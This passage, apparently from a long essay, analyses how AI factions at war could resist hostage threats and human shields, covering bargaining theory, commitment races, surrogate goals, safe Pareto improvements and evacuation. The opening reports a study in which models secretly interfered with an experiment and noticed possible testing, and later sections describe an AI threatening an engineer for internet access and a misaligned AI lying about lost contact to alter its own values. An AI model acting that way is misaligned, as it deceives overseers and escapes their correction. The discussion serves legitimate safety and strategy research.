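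The constitution also asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed", a line quoted in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). This consistency helps developers check their models, but it would also make an adversary's tests on a stolen copy more accurate.

Models don't always behave as their developers ask. Lynch and colleagues staged a scenario in which an AI working in a laboratory had objected to an experiment on another model's ability to report on itself. They ran it 20 times for each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work in 13 runs but told the team each time. No human life was at stake, so applying these results to war is a stretch. But they suggest that if a faction's commanders won't give in, an adversary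 could show the hostages to the faction's AI and hope that it disobeys them.

Twenty runs are too few to show how often a model behaves a certain way. A model that never interfered in 20 runs could still do so about 16% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test, and a model may act differently when it thinks so. In a real war, an AI that has seen thousands of invented hostages during training might mistake real ones for another exercise.

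Neither Drinkall nor Payne varied the number of people around a target to find out when a model would stop attacking, and neither gave one side captives to trade. Their simulations show how readily some models escalate, but provide much less evidence of how far an adversary could exploit a model's concern for life. The results may also not apply to a faction's AI, since a faction would probably train its own for war instead of using a public chatbot.

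Lynch and colleagues found their scenarios by deliberately searching for failures, so their rates probably exaggerate how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. An adversary with a stolen copy of the AI would search the same way. It could try thousands of combinations of hostages, wording and deadlines, and would need only one that made the AI give in.

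## Refusing, retaliating and committing in advance

An adversary that tests threats on a stolen AI will find none that work if the AI never gives in. If an adversary makes a threat anyway, hostages may die because the AI refused. But adversaries who know it will refuse have little reason to take hostages.

In the earlier bargain over 100 units of computing capacity, once B has committed to killing if A refuses, A does better by giving in, since that leaves A with 47 units instead of nothing. But if B can see beforehand that A always refuses, B makes no threat and A keeps 65 units.

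### When refusal pays

This works only if B judges A's policy accurately and did not commit to its threat before learning that policy. In the table, a B that committed first makes its threat whatever A's policy is. Any other B threatens only if it expects to gain, though it may wrongly expect A to give in or to refuse. In every case, B carries out its threat if A refuses.

| Chance that B committed first | Chance that B misjudges A | A always pays | A always refuses | A refuses 39% of the time |
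|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 47 | 65 | 65 |
| 0% | 20% | 50.6 | 52 | 57.7 |
| 20% | 0% | 47 | 52 | 57.7 |
| 20% | 20% | 49.9 | 41.6 | 51.9 |

If B never misjudges A, always refusing is better than always giving in as long as the chance that B committed first is below about 28%. If B never commits first, refusing is better as long as B misjudges A less than about 22% of the time. Refusing is still better if only one of these problems has a 20% chance, but giving in is better if both do. If B asked for only 5 units more than its normal share, giving in would be better once the chance that B had committed first rose above 8%.

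The result in the last column is better because A refuses just often enough to make threats unprofitable. B would average 34.7 units by threatening, slightly less than the 35 it gets without a threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has proposed this kind of partial refusal for unfair offers in general. But if B did make a threat, A would have to follow through on its policy, which means choosing at random, with a 39% chance of refusing and letting the people die.

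### Deciding as if the threat had not yet arrived

Some decision theorists think an agent should refuse even if it never announced a policy and the threat has already arrived. An *updateless* agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it was in. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a closely related view in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), using a case of mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1 million each. Once she starts it, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She is very good at predicting people, and she starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay.

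Causal decision theory, the most popular view among philosophers, considers what each act would cause from now on. It recommends the act *a* that maximises

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

where V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" means setting something by hand and working out what follows. The program is already running, so the victim should pay. Leaving out the symbols for the agent's model of the world, functional decision theory instead maximises

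E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

Here the agent imagines changing how its whole decision procedure responds to a blackmail letter. The blackmailer's prediction depends on that response too. If the response is to refuse, the blackmailer would almost certainly never have started the program, so the agent should refuse even after receiving the letter.

In this example, the harm is a thousand times the payment, so refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens a refuser less than about one time in a thousand. The blackmailer would have to be very good at predicting who will refuse. The ratio of the harm to the demand would be similar if an adversary threatened a city to get one shipment of chips.

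The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, calls such advice insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks you should obviously pay a blackmailer $1 to escape ruin if you know that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. People who refuse may face less blackmail, but you are already being blackmailed and can't change that. Schwarz also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what would be true if a mathematical function gave a different output. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a similar gap as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

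An AI faction can get most of the benefit without settling this dispute. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an agent following causal decision theory can also commit in advance to any policy that looks good at that point. Engineers who foresee a threat can therefore build in a refusal, so updateless reasoning matters mainly for threats nobody foresaw.

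### Racing to commit

B can reason the same way. If it commits to a threat before it learns A's policy, A's refusal can no longer deter it. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) calls the result a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. It arises between agents who judge options only by their expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past malice created the situation. Kokotajlo calls such agents "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and "cowards" because they give in to threats they believe. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and one can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but they crash if both do this at once.

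An agent is first in this race if it commits before it has learned, or worked out, what the other has committed to, regardless of which one commits earlier in time. This gives agents a reason to stay ignorant, since one that studies its opponent carefully may discover a commitment that it then has to give way to.

The people can die even if neither side set out to threaten anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each alter their own code to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war because their ideas of fairness differ slightly. If one of them values human life, people may die as a result.

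Kokotajlo suggests that threats and costly fights, though fairly rare among people today, could be more common among AIs, because AIs could bind themselves far more easily, by changing their code, and some might be harder to punish. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

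Updateless reasoning doesn't end the race. According to DiGiovanni, two updateless agents will each make demands that don't depend on what they learn about the other's, so they are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's move. Each has a reason to drive straight if it expects the other to swerve, and their expectations may differ. Martín Soto argues much the same in a discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. An agent that lets its later choices depend on new information can respond better, but others can also exploit it. Agents who start with different beliefs will weigh this benefit and risk differently, and can clash.

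Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it reacts to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but doesn't think this prevents clashes. Soto also doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem automatically, since a smarter AI will find it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself.

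Yudkowsky has also suggested a way for two sides with different ideas of fairness to avoid a fight. Each makes a series of offers that are gradually worse for itself and very slightly worse for the other side too, until their offers meet. Neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI called Friendly proposing this to a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy declines because it is confident that Friendly would otherwise back down, and it fears that having a way to avoid a fight would encourage Friendly to demand more. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands if Clippy accepts, but to make that promise believable, it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined.

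DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but objects to treating a fair policy as sufficient. A fair policy protects people only if the other side responds to it, and an adversary that has already decided to ignore A's policy will not.

### Bargains that threats cannot shift

If both sides accepted a way of sharing gains that didn't reward threats, neither would need to race to commit first. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor looks for such a method, starting from a rule that matches Nash's formula when two players can pay each other. Suppose Bob has a button that would cost Alice $1,000 and cost him nothing. Under that rule, Bob gets $500 for not pressing it. He would get more if he invented a more harmful button, even though he doesn't want to press either one.

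Diffractor first proposed measuring gains from what each side would do for its own benefit if talks failed. In the bargain between A and B, this restores the 65 to 35 split, because B gains nothing by killing once talks have failed. But many games have several outcomes in which each side is doing the best it can, so the two sides would first have to bargain over which one to start from.

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In the smallest case, only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. They choose the action that gives them the largest combined payoff. Bob gets the most he could have got by pursuing his own interests, perhaps plus a cent to persuade him, and Alice gets the rest.

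With the $1,000 button, Bob's best result without payment is zero, so Alice owes him nothing. If he could instead earn $41 from something that would cost her $60, Alice should pay him $41 not to do it, which leaves her $19 better off. Bob can therefore charge for giving up something he would profit from, but not for harm he would do only to get paid.

When both sides can act, the ROSE value averages the outcomes of two imagined games. In each, one side moves first and takes as much as it can while leaving the other willing to cooperate. The other side then takes any further gains the two can make together.

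One reader objected that this treats an honest baker badly. If Bob has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away, Alice owes him only a cent. The reader's solution was that Bob should agree on a price before he spends a dollar on ingredients, because he can then insist on getting that dollar back.

A more serious problem, which Diffractor acknowledges, is that conditional threats still benefit whoever makes them. Bob's button does the same damage whatever Alice does, but a hostage-taker arranges for every response except surrender to end in deaths. The ROSE value only limits how much the hostage-taker gains. In a simple bargain under ROSE, each side starts from the most it could take without leaving the other worse off than if talks broke down, and both give up equal amounts from there. With B's threat in place, A could take at most 94 units and B could take all 100. Each gives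 up 47, so A gets 47 and B gets 53, the same as under Nash's formula.

The difference appears when the threat is much worse. If A would lose 134 units from the deaths instead of 40, it gets nothing under Nash's formula but still gets 47 under the ROSE value, because B can't take more than the 100 units that exist. Under the ROSE value, B would gain nothing by threatening a continent when threatening a city already makes A willing to hand over everything. That would help protect the people on the continent, but only if B accepts the rule. An adversary that would do better under Nash's formula, and can prove that it will carry out its threats, has no obvious reason to accept it.

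### Retaliating against an enemy with no people

A faction that can't dissuade its enemy from making threats can increase what the enemy loses by carrying them out. In Baumann's earlier example, Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys $10,000 of Bob's money. *Factors of extortion scenarios* then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, pressing her button costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. Bob's loss is then 4.4 times Alice's, down from 20 times.

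If Alice demands $1,000 and must carry out her threat if Bob refuses, she profits on average only if the chance that he refuses is below 67% without his button, or below 29% with it. Nash's formula makes the counterthreat look much less useful because it assumes that the two sides always reach a deal. Under that formula, Bob's button reduces Alice's share of his money only from $4,750 to $4,250.

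Baumann also suggests that victims could punish threats even when they aren't carried out, or promise to defend each other. If Alice's button would take $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob, she could extort them one at a time. If all ten were sure to retaliate together, she would risk as much as before to extort any one of them, for a much smaller reward. Most agents would benefit from such an alliance, but each would prefer to leave the work and danger to the others. Outsiders can also mistake preparations to retaliate for preparations to attack.

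An indifferent adversary may have no people of its own, but a caring faction can still threaten its computers or whatever it is trying to build. These threats are easier to believe than the adversary's threat to kill, because destroying the adversary's data centres after a massacre would protect the survivors.

Retaliation can fail if the massacre also kills the people who would retaliate. Leaving retaliation to machines solves that problem but adds the risk of an accidental attack. The threat of retaliation also fails to deter an AI that expects its enemies to destroy it whatever it does.

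Retaliation may also fail to deter an AI if a copy or later version could act on its threat. Baumann imagines an AI that demands internet access from an engineer and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over the world by other means. The threat fails if the engineer can destroy the AI, unless the AI persuades him that a future version would carry it out. Baumann suggests making sure that all future agents are vulnerable or risk-averse enough for retaliation to deter them. For AIs, this could mean limiting secret backups or letting them own things they would hate to lose.

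### Letting hostages die

If a faction gives in and the adversary keeps its word, the hostages live, so a faction that cared about nothing else would always give in. Refusing makes sense only because conceding also means losing something the faction values. If it would lose only computing capacity, the faction is risking lives to keep computers. The case for refusing is much stronger when the concession would lead to other deaths.

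Suppose an adversary can take 1,000 hostages, and meeting its demand would lead to 400 deaths elsewhere. The adversary can read the faction's policy, but there is a 20% chance that it committed to the threat before doing so. If the faction's policy is to give in, the adversary always makes the threat and 400 people die. If the policy is to refuse, the adversary makes the threat only when it has already committed, so an average of 200 people die. A faction that values lives should therefore choose refusal in advance. But once the adversary holds the hostages, refusing leads to 1,000 deaths instead of 400.

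Schwarz's objection is stronger here than in the $1 case. The average of 200 deaths includes cases in which nobody takes hostages, but here hostages have already been taken. If no other adversary will ever learn what the faction did, refusing now deters no one. But if this argument could persuade an AI, its enemies would know that it gives in to threats and would threaten it every time, so it would not get the low average.

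In a long war, the faction rarely has to choose between these views, because other adversaries are watching and a refusal protects the people they might threaten next. This is the usual argument for a no-concessions policy. The disagreement matters when a threat is secret or is the last one the faction will face. Engineers who care about lives would still have good reason to build an AI that refuses in those cases, though they might beg it to give in if such a threat were actually made.

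Everyone might accept a policy of refusal in advance if the danger were evenly spread, since each person would be less likely to die under it. But if the adversary can reach only the towns near the border, their residents would bear nearly all the risk, while people elsewhere would get much of the benefit. The residents would have a fair claim to extra protection, or to a say in the policy.

### Rules against certain acts

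Some moral views forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, as Claude's absolute limits do. An AI that follows such a rule refuses regardless of the number of hostages, so an adversary can predict the refusal without estimating how much the AI values anything. The AI also doesn't have to rush to commit itself before the adversary does, because its developers adopted the rule long before the threat, and for other reasons.

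An AI that weighs outcomes could reach the same answer by choosing a policy instead of judging each act separately. But it would need to estimate how well the adversary predicts it and whether the adversary committed first, and the adversary can manipulate both estimates. In the first row of the earlier table, where B predicts perfectly and never commits first, A should refuse. A might give in, though, if B could fake evidence that it had committed before learning A's policy. This wouldn't work if A followed a fixed rule, because A's response wouldn't depend on either estimate.

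The protection covers only the acts on the list, and Claude's list leaves out most of what a hostage-taker would want. A broader rule against giving in to any threat needs a definition of a threat. Suppose an adversary secretly poisons a city's water and then offers to sell the antidote for computer chips. Once the water is poisoned, the trade benefits both sides, but it counts as extortion if the definition considers who caused the poisoning. Following the rule would then mean refusing the trade and letting the city die. An adversary could also look for demands that the definition doesn't cover.

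The case for weighing outcomes is strongest when the stakes are extreme. A rule that holds against a thousand hostages also holds against a threat to everyone alive. If the threat is real and the forbidden act would do less harm, following the rule could leave nobody for it to protect. An exception for catastrophes would avoid that, but an adversary would then know how large a threat to make.

### Why refusal does little against shields

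An adversary that uses human shields makes no demand, so the faction has nothing to refuse. The nearest equivalent to refusal is Artz's proposal never to let shields prevent a strike. If the faction judges the deaths at a typical target to be five times as bad as the strike is good, this policy beats sparing every shielded target only if it keeps people away from more than 80% of targets.

An adversary indifferent to human life has little reason to cooperate. A failed threat leaves it worse off, as when B loses 4 units by killing, but a failed shield often doesn't, because it would have lost the target anyway. Keeping people near the target is therefore worthwhile if there is even a small chance that the attacker will hesitate.

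A policy of always striking might work where shields take a lot of effort and resources to hold, for instance if the adversary has to capture, guard and feed them. Artz's argument is strongest in those cases. It is much weaker for a data centre beneath a city, where the residents need no guards and the location may also be useful for its power supply or cover.

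## Redirecting threats and protecting the people threatened

A faction that refuses every demand will still lose people when an adversary misjudges it or has already committed to a threat. Other defences aim to keep people alive even when the adversary carries out its threat, either by giving the adversary something harmless to threaten instead or by putting people out of its reach.

### Surrogate goals

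A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that someone gives an AI so that opponents will aim their threats at that goal instead of at people. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice expects Bob to demand money and threaten to kill her. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now get the same money by threatening to make the sphere, and if she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

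People can't easily change their values like this, but engineers might do it for an AI. In the earlier bargain over 100 units of computing capacity, B could kill a large number of people at a cost to itself of 4 units, and A would have given up 40 units to prevent it. Suppose that 10,000 people are at risk, and that A's engineers make its AI care exactly as much about B burning 4 units' worth of its own chips. Nash's formula gives the same division for either threat:

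| B's threat | A's share if they agree | B's share if they agree | A's real payoff if talks fail | B's payoff if talks fail | Deaths if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the people | 47 | 53 | 0 | 6 | 10,000 |
| Burn its own chips | 47 | 53 | 40 | 6 | None |

If talks fail one time in ten, the surrogate goal saves 1,000 lives on average and raises A's average payoff from 42.3 units to 46.3. B's average stays at 48.3, so B has no reason to object. But A still gives up 18 units more than it would if B couldn't threaten anyone, and B can use those units in the war.

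A faction that usually refuses would benefit more from a surrogate goal. When there was a 20% chance that B had committed to its threat first, a faction that always refused averaged 52 units. A surrogate goal would raise that average to 60, because B would burn chips in the cases where it would otherwise have killed people.

On these numbers B is indifferent between the two threats, so it might still threaten the people. A could change the harmless threat so that carrying it out would use slightly less of B's resources. If A's AI were as averse to the burning of 3.5 units of chips as to the deaths, B would prefer to threaten the chips, and A would get 46.75 units instead of 47. Reducing the resources needed much further would be a mistake, because if B needed none, A's share would fall to 45 units, and B would find a threat worth making at up to a 44% chance of refusal instead of 38%. A could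 instead make its AI less willing to give in to threats against people, but Baumann warns that threateners may punish changes that make threats less profitable, and the punishment would fall on what the target really cares about.

The goal also must not distract the AI from its other work, so Baumann chose an object that rarely occurs naturally. Alternatively, the AI could care about the event only when someone brings it about as a threat, but it would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade.

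An adversary that wants the largest possible threat might also threaten both the people and the chips. Baumann proposes a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that burning more chips is always worse and the adversary doesn't need to add people to make the threat larger.

A harder problem for a faction at war is that almost anyone can burn chips, but few can release a plague. If A's AI gave in to every threat to burn chips, opponents who could never have hurt anyone would start making demands. The AI should therefore take a threat to burn chips seriously only from an adversary that could have carried out the threat against people, and only as seriously as it would have taken that threat. This requires good intelligence about the adversary's weapons. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a related difficulty, which is that the two sides usually don't know exactly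 how attractive each threat is.

Several factions may also care about the same people. A threat to kill Alice pressures her relatives, but a threat to make a platinum sphere doesn't, so an adversary that wants something from the whole family would still threaten her life. Allies that want to protect a city this way would need to coordinate their surrogate goals.

### Tests on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens instead to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. The model has to decide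 whether to give in, and it should be equally likely to do so in both versions. Each scenario also had a third version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats at the same rate as real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this. Such an AI has accidentally acquired surrogate goals, and anyone who discovers this can extort it with almost no effort.

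The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, here of the responses it should give. The third method split the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation:

1. Detect whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, translate it into the ordinary threat that the threatener would otherwise have made.
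3. Respond to the translated threat.

The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned the model to translate. Separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. In the last step the model receives only the ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work, its response can't depend on which threat the opponent actually made.

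Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. To look for side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues also gave the models 1,216 scenarios in which they could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%, and the simple prompt by a little over 5% when models could reason before answering and more than 10% when they couldn't. The simple prompt also greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's. The researchers favour the three-step method, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that the method gave usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios with that model.

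These models are old. The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from March 2024, and the researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before publishing. Current models follow complicated instructions much better, so a simple prompt might now be enough.

The study also left out the threatener, so it shows that a model can treat burning money like an ordinary threat, but not that an opponent would choose to burn money. Real targets have more than two possible responses. A faction threatened with a plague can start making vaccines, but it's unclear what the equivalent response would be if the adversary threatened to burn chips instead. Oesterheld and colleagues raise the same problem using the example of a business that could answer negative advertisements with positive ones.

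### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to a game that leaves no player worse off however the original game would have been played. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced safe Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, where they asked whether people who send representatives to play for them could all gain by giving those representatives different goals. Such changes are attractive because two sides can agree to them without first agreeing on who would have won.

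*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken. Each driver can dare or swerve. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 points and the second none. The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects a concession.

Before they drive, the two agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them together. They also commit to an outcome for each combination, which can include a payment from one to the other:

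| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How they get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

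Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same choice as before on a different scale and have no reason to write anything other than what they would have done on the road. Two drivers who each expect the other to swerve could never agree on who should give way, but they can both agree to use the paper. Some danger remains, because two stubborn drivers still crash five times in twelve.

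Earlier work on these paper games allowed players to commit only to moves in the original game. The 2026 paper adds three further commitments:

- Players can destroy some of their own payoff. This makes improvements possible in a few more games, but in a two-player game where the older method fails, it can help only one of the players.
- Players can pay each other, as in the table. An improvement then always exists if none of the outcomes they might reach by default has the highest total payoff available, and in some other games as well.
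- Players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write. An improvement then exists in almost every game where the players aren't simply dividing a fixed total, provided that somebody will buy the contract.

The last of these could prevent the crash altogether. In ordinary symmetric Chicken, with no option to concede, the drivers' payoffs total −18 if they crash and 6 otherwise. The drivers promise that if both write "dare", they will both swerve and pay the contract's buyer the difference of 24 points. Each then ends up with −9, the same payoff as in a crash, without crashing. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a point, and the drivers share that price whatever happens.

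For two AI factions, this would replace a massacre with a very large payment. Both sides must still consider the loss as bad as war, or the threat of war would no longer influence the bargain in the same way. But the mathematics assumes that players can pay any amount and that their commitments hold. A faction facing ruin would rather fight than pay, and it may be hard to find an outsider strong enough to collect the payment.

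Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. With payments, many more of the games had improvements than with earlier methods, and the gains were larger. So the method isn't limited to Chicken, though real wars don't have random payoffs. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because players can divide the gains in many ways.

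In another safe Pareto improvement, from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AIs make their usual demands, but if talks fail they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The agenda mentions single combat between champions as a precedent, along with counting coup, the Plains Indian practice of winning honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

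### Why an adversary might not agree

If failed talks kill nobody, A's commanders may tell their AI to refuse more often, which is another case of moral hazard. B would expect this and go back to threatening people. DiGiovanni therefore wants each side to show that its demands are no higher than they would have been if the other side had rejected the improvement. It may also help to give the AI its surrogate goal before anyone decides what to demand. The AI then still treats the threat as serious when it sets its demands, whereas commanders who set them afterwards know that nobody will die.

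The two sides might also insist on different improvements, or one might reject them all to look tough. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about what each side believes, AIs that can read each other's code will prefer to renegotiate when their demands conflict. Each then does at least as well as if it had given in completely. In the earlier example where A demanded 65 units and B demanded 53, A would get at least 47 and B at least 35, instead of 0 and 6. The assumptions matter because a side that expects renegotiation to make its opponent greedier may still refuse.

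Even if an adversary likes the idea, a surrogate goal works only if the adversary believes that A's AI has really adopted it. Baumann points out that after adopting a surrogate goal, Alice has a strong reason to keep it secret, so she should announce it beforehand. If Bob thinks it's a trick, he will threaten her life as before, which leaves her no worse off than if she had done nothing. If B stole a copy of A's AI, B could check the goal, which is one of the few ways the theft could help A.

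Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that checking someone's goals takes more transparency than human decision-makers can probably provide. They prefer promises about actions, because others can see afterwards whether the players kept them. Courts or concern for reputation can then enforce the promises. Neither may be much use during a war to the death, so AI factions might have to rely on inspecting each other's goals.

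Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. That might help in a rare disaster, but a badly aligned AI could abuse the exception by claiming to have lost contact and calling any change it wanted a surrogate goal.

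### An empty site in place of a human shield

The same idea could in principle replace human shields. The caring faction could promise to treat a marked, empty site as if fifty thousand people lived above it. The adversary would move its data centre there and leave the city alone. If the faction would not have attacked the data centre under the city, it loses nothing by sparing it at the empty site. If it decides the target is too important to spare, it can destroy the data centre without killing the city's residents.

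An attacker loses a good reason to hold back when its target moves from an inhabited city to an empty field. The faction would be most tempted to break its promise once the adversary had moved all its computers to marked sites, because it could then destroy them all in one night without killing a single civilian. An adversary that foresaw this would keep its computers in the city. It would move them only if the faction gave its AI a genuine aversion to striking marked sites and let the adversary inspect the AI, or if the adversary could punish a broken promise.

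The faction would also need to limit the number of marks, because the adversary has only so many people to use as shields but could paint a symbol on any roof. The fairest limit would be the number of targets that the adversary could otherwise have shielded with people, though the two sides would probably dispute that number. A mark also doesn't provide the electricity, workers or concealment that a city does. The arrangement looks most promising for minor targets in a long war, where the faction would normally hold its fire and a broken promise would have consequences later.

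### Keeping human values out of an AI

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) suggests that early AIs should never have the information needed to identify fates worse than everyone's quick death, which he calls "hyperexistential" risks. An AI that contains a complete description of what people value also contains, in effect, a description of the worst thing anyone could do to them. An extortionist could threaten to do it, and a small error that reversed the AI's goals could make the AI pursue it. People who label outcomes for an early AI could give death and everything worse the same label.

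In the bargaining example, suppose A would give up 40 units to prevent a group of people from being killed and 134 to prevent their torture. A threat of torture would reduce A's share from 65 units to nothing. If A's AI counted both killing and torture as a loss of 40, a threat of torture would leave A with 47 units, the same as a threat to kill, so an adversary would gain nothing by threatening torture instead. The AI would still give in to ordinary threats to kill, so the proposal does little for most hostages.

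Keeping an AI ignorant of suffering also makes it a worse guardian. If it had to choose between a quick death and years of torture for the same people, it wouldn't know which to prevent. The proposal suits an AI built for a narrow task better than one that advises a government. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including detailed accounts of suffering, so developers would struggle to keep this knowledge from them.

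Yudkowsky also considered a version of the surrogate goal in which the AI thinks the worst possible event is the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain code on it. He thought this would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would make the paper if the AI didn't mind, and would build a successor that didn't. Baumann replies that engineers could make an AI care about keeping its new values, and that an AI which follows the policy it would have been best to choose in advance would take threats to make the paper seriously without changing its values.

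### Moving people out of danger

All these proposals depend on how an AI or its enemy thinks. Physical protection works even if the adversary is confused or dishonest, but it costs money, and some of it restricts people's lives.

| Measure | Main expense | Cost in freedom | Leverage it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | Transport, housing, lost work | People lose their homes, sometimes for good | Human shields, threats to a particular city |
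| Rescue | Intelligence and trained troops | Hostages can't choose whether to take the risk | Hostages |
| Shelters | Extra construction | Confinement during attacks | Threats to bomb a city, and some human shields |
| Defence against disease | Monitoring, protective equipment, vaccines | Laboratory controls, quarantine | Threats to release a plague |
| Remote data centres | Power lines, land, moving staff | Limits on where companies can build | Human shields |

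Evacuation can remove an adversary's protection completely, as when the United Nations moved its troops out of Bosnian Serb reach before NATO's larger air campaign. Evacuation is much harder when the people live under the adversary's control, because the adversary can close the roads to keep them there, as Islamic State did in Mosul.

An attacker that warns people to leave may also be forcing them out of their homes. On 13 October 2023, Israel told about 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to move south within 24 hours. The Fourth Geneva Convention bans an occupying power from forcibly transferring civilians, but lets it evacuate an area for their safety or for imperative military reasons. The occupying power must bring them back as soon as the fighting there has ended. A faction that values human life therefore needs to provide somewhere safe to go and a way home when it evacuates a city.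 People who stay because they are ill or afraid are still civilians.

An adversary could also exploit the faction's willingness to evacuate its own cities by threatening a different one every week. If each evacuation uses 10 units of the faction's resources and each threat uses none of the adversary's, the faction will have lost 40 units after four false alarms, as much as it would have given up to prevent the killing. It can lose less by evacuating only when it has other evidence of an attack, but it will then sometimes leave people in danger.

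Shelters protect people without moving them far. Switzerland has required them in new buildings since the 1960s and has places for more than its whole population. Shelters could also weaken human shields if the attacker gives a warning, since people can reach a basement faster than anyone can move a data centre. If shelters would save two-thirds of the civilians in Humphreys's model, the weight of the expected deaths falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the share of fighters who can safely hide among civilians falls from 60% to 20%. The adversary may respond by locking the shelters or filling them with computers.

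### Rescuing hostages

Rescue attempts have had very different results. At Entebbe in 1976, Israeli commandos brought home 102 of 106 hostages. In Munich four years earlier, all nine Israeli hostages died when a German rescue attempt failed. Israeli troops rescued only eight living hostages from Gaza, where 251 people had been taken. An average success rate would therefore be a poor guide to any particular raid, especially since commanders prefer to attempt the raids that look easiest.

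How safe a rescue must be depends on the alternative. In the earlier kidnapping example, a hostage had a 40% chance of dying if the faction refused to pay and a 10% chance if it paid. A raid with a 25% risk of death would be better for the hostage than refusing but worse than paying. The raid might still be the best choice overall, because the captor gets no ransom and loses its hostages.

A captor can make rescue harder by spreading hostages out. Suppose it keeps 100 hostages in ten places, and a raid on each place has an 80% chance of success. Raiding them all at once would free 80 people on average, but the chance of freeing everyone would be about 11%. Raiding them one at a time would warn the remaining guards, who may have orders to kill.

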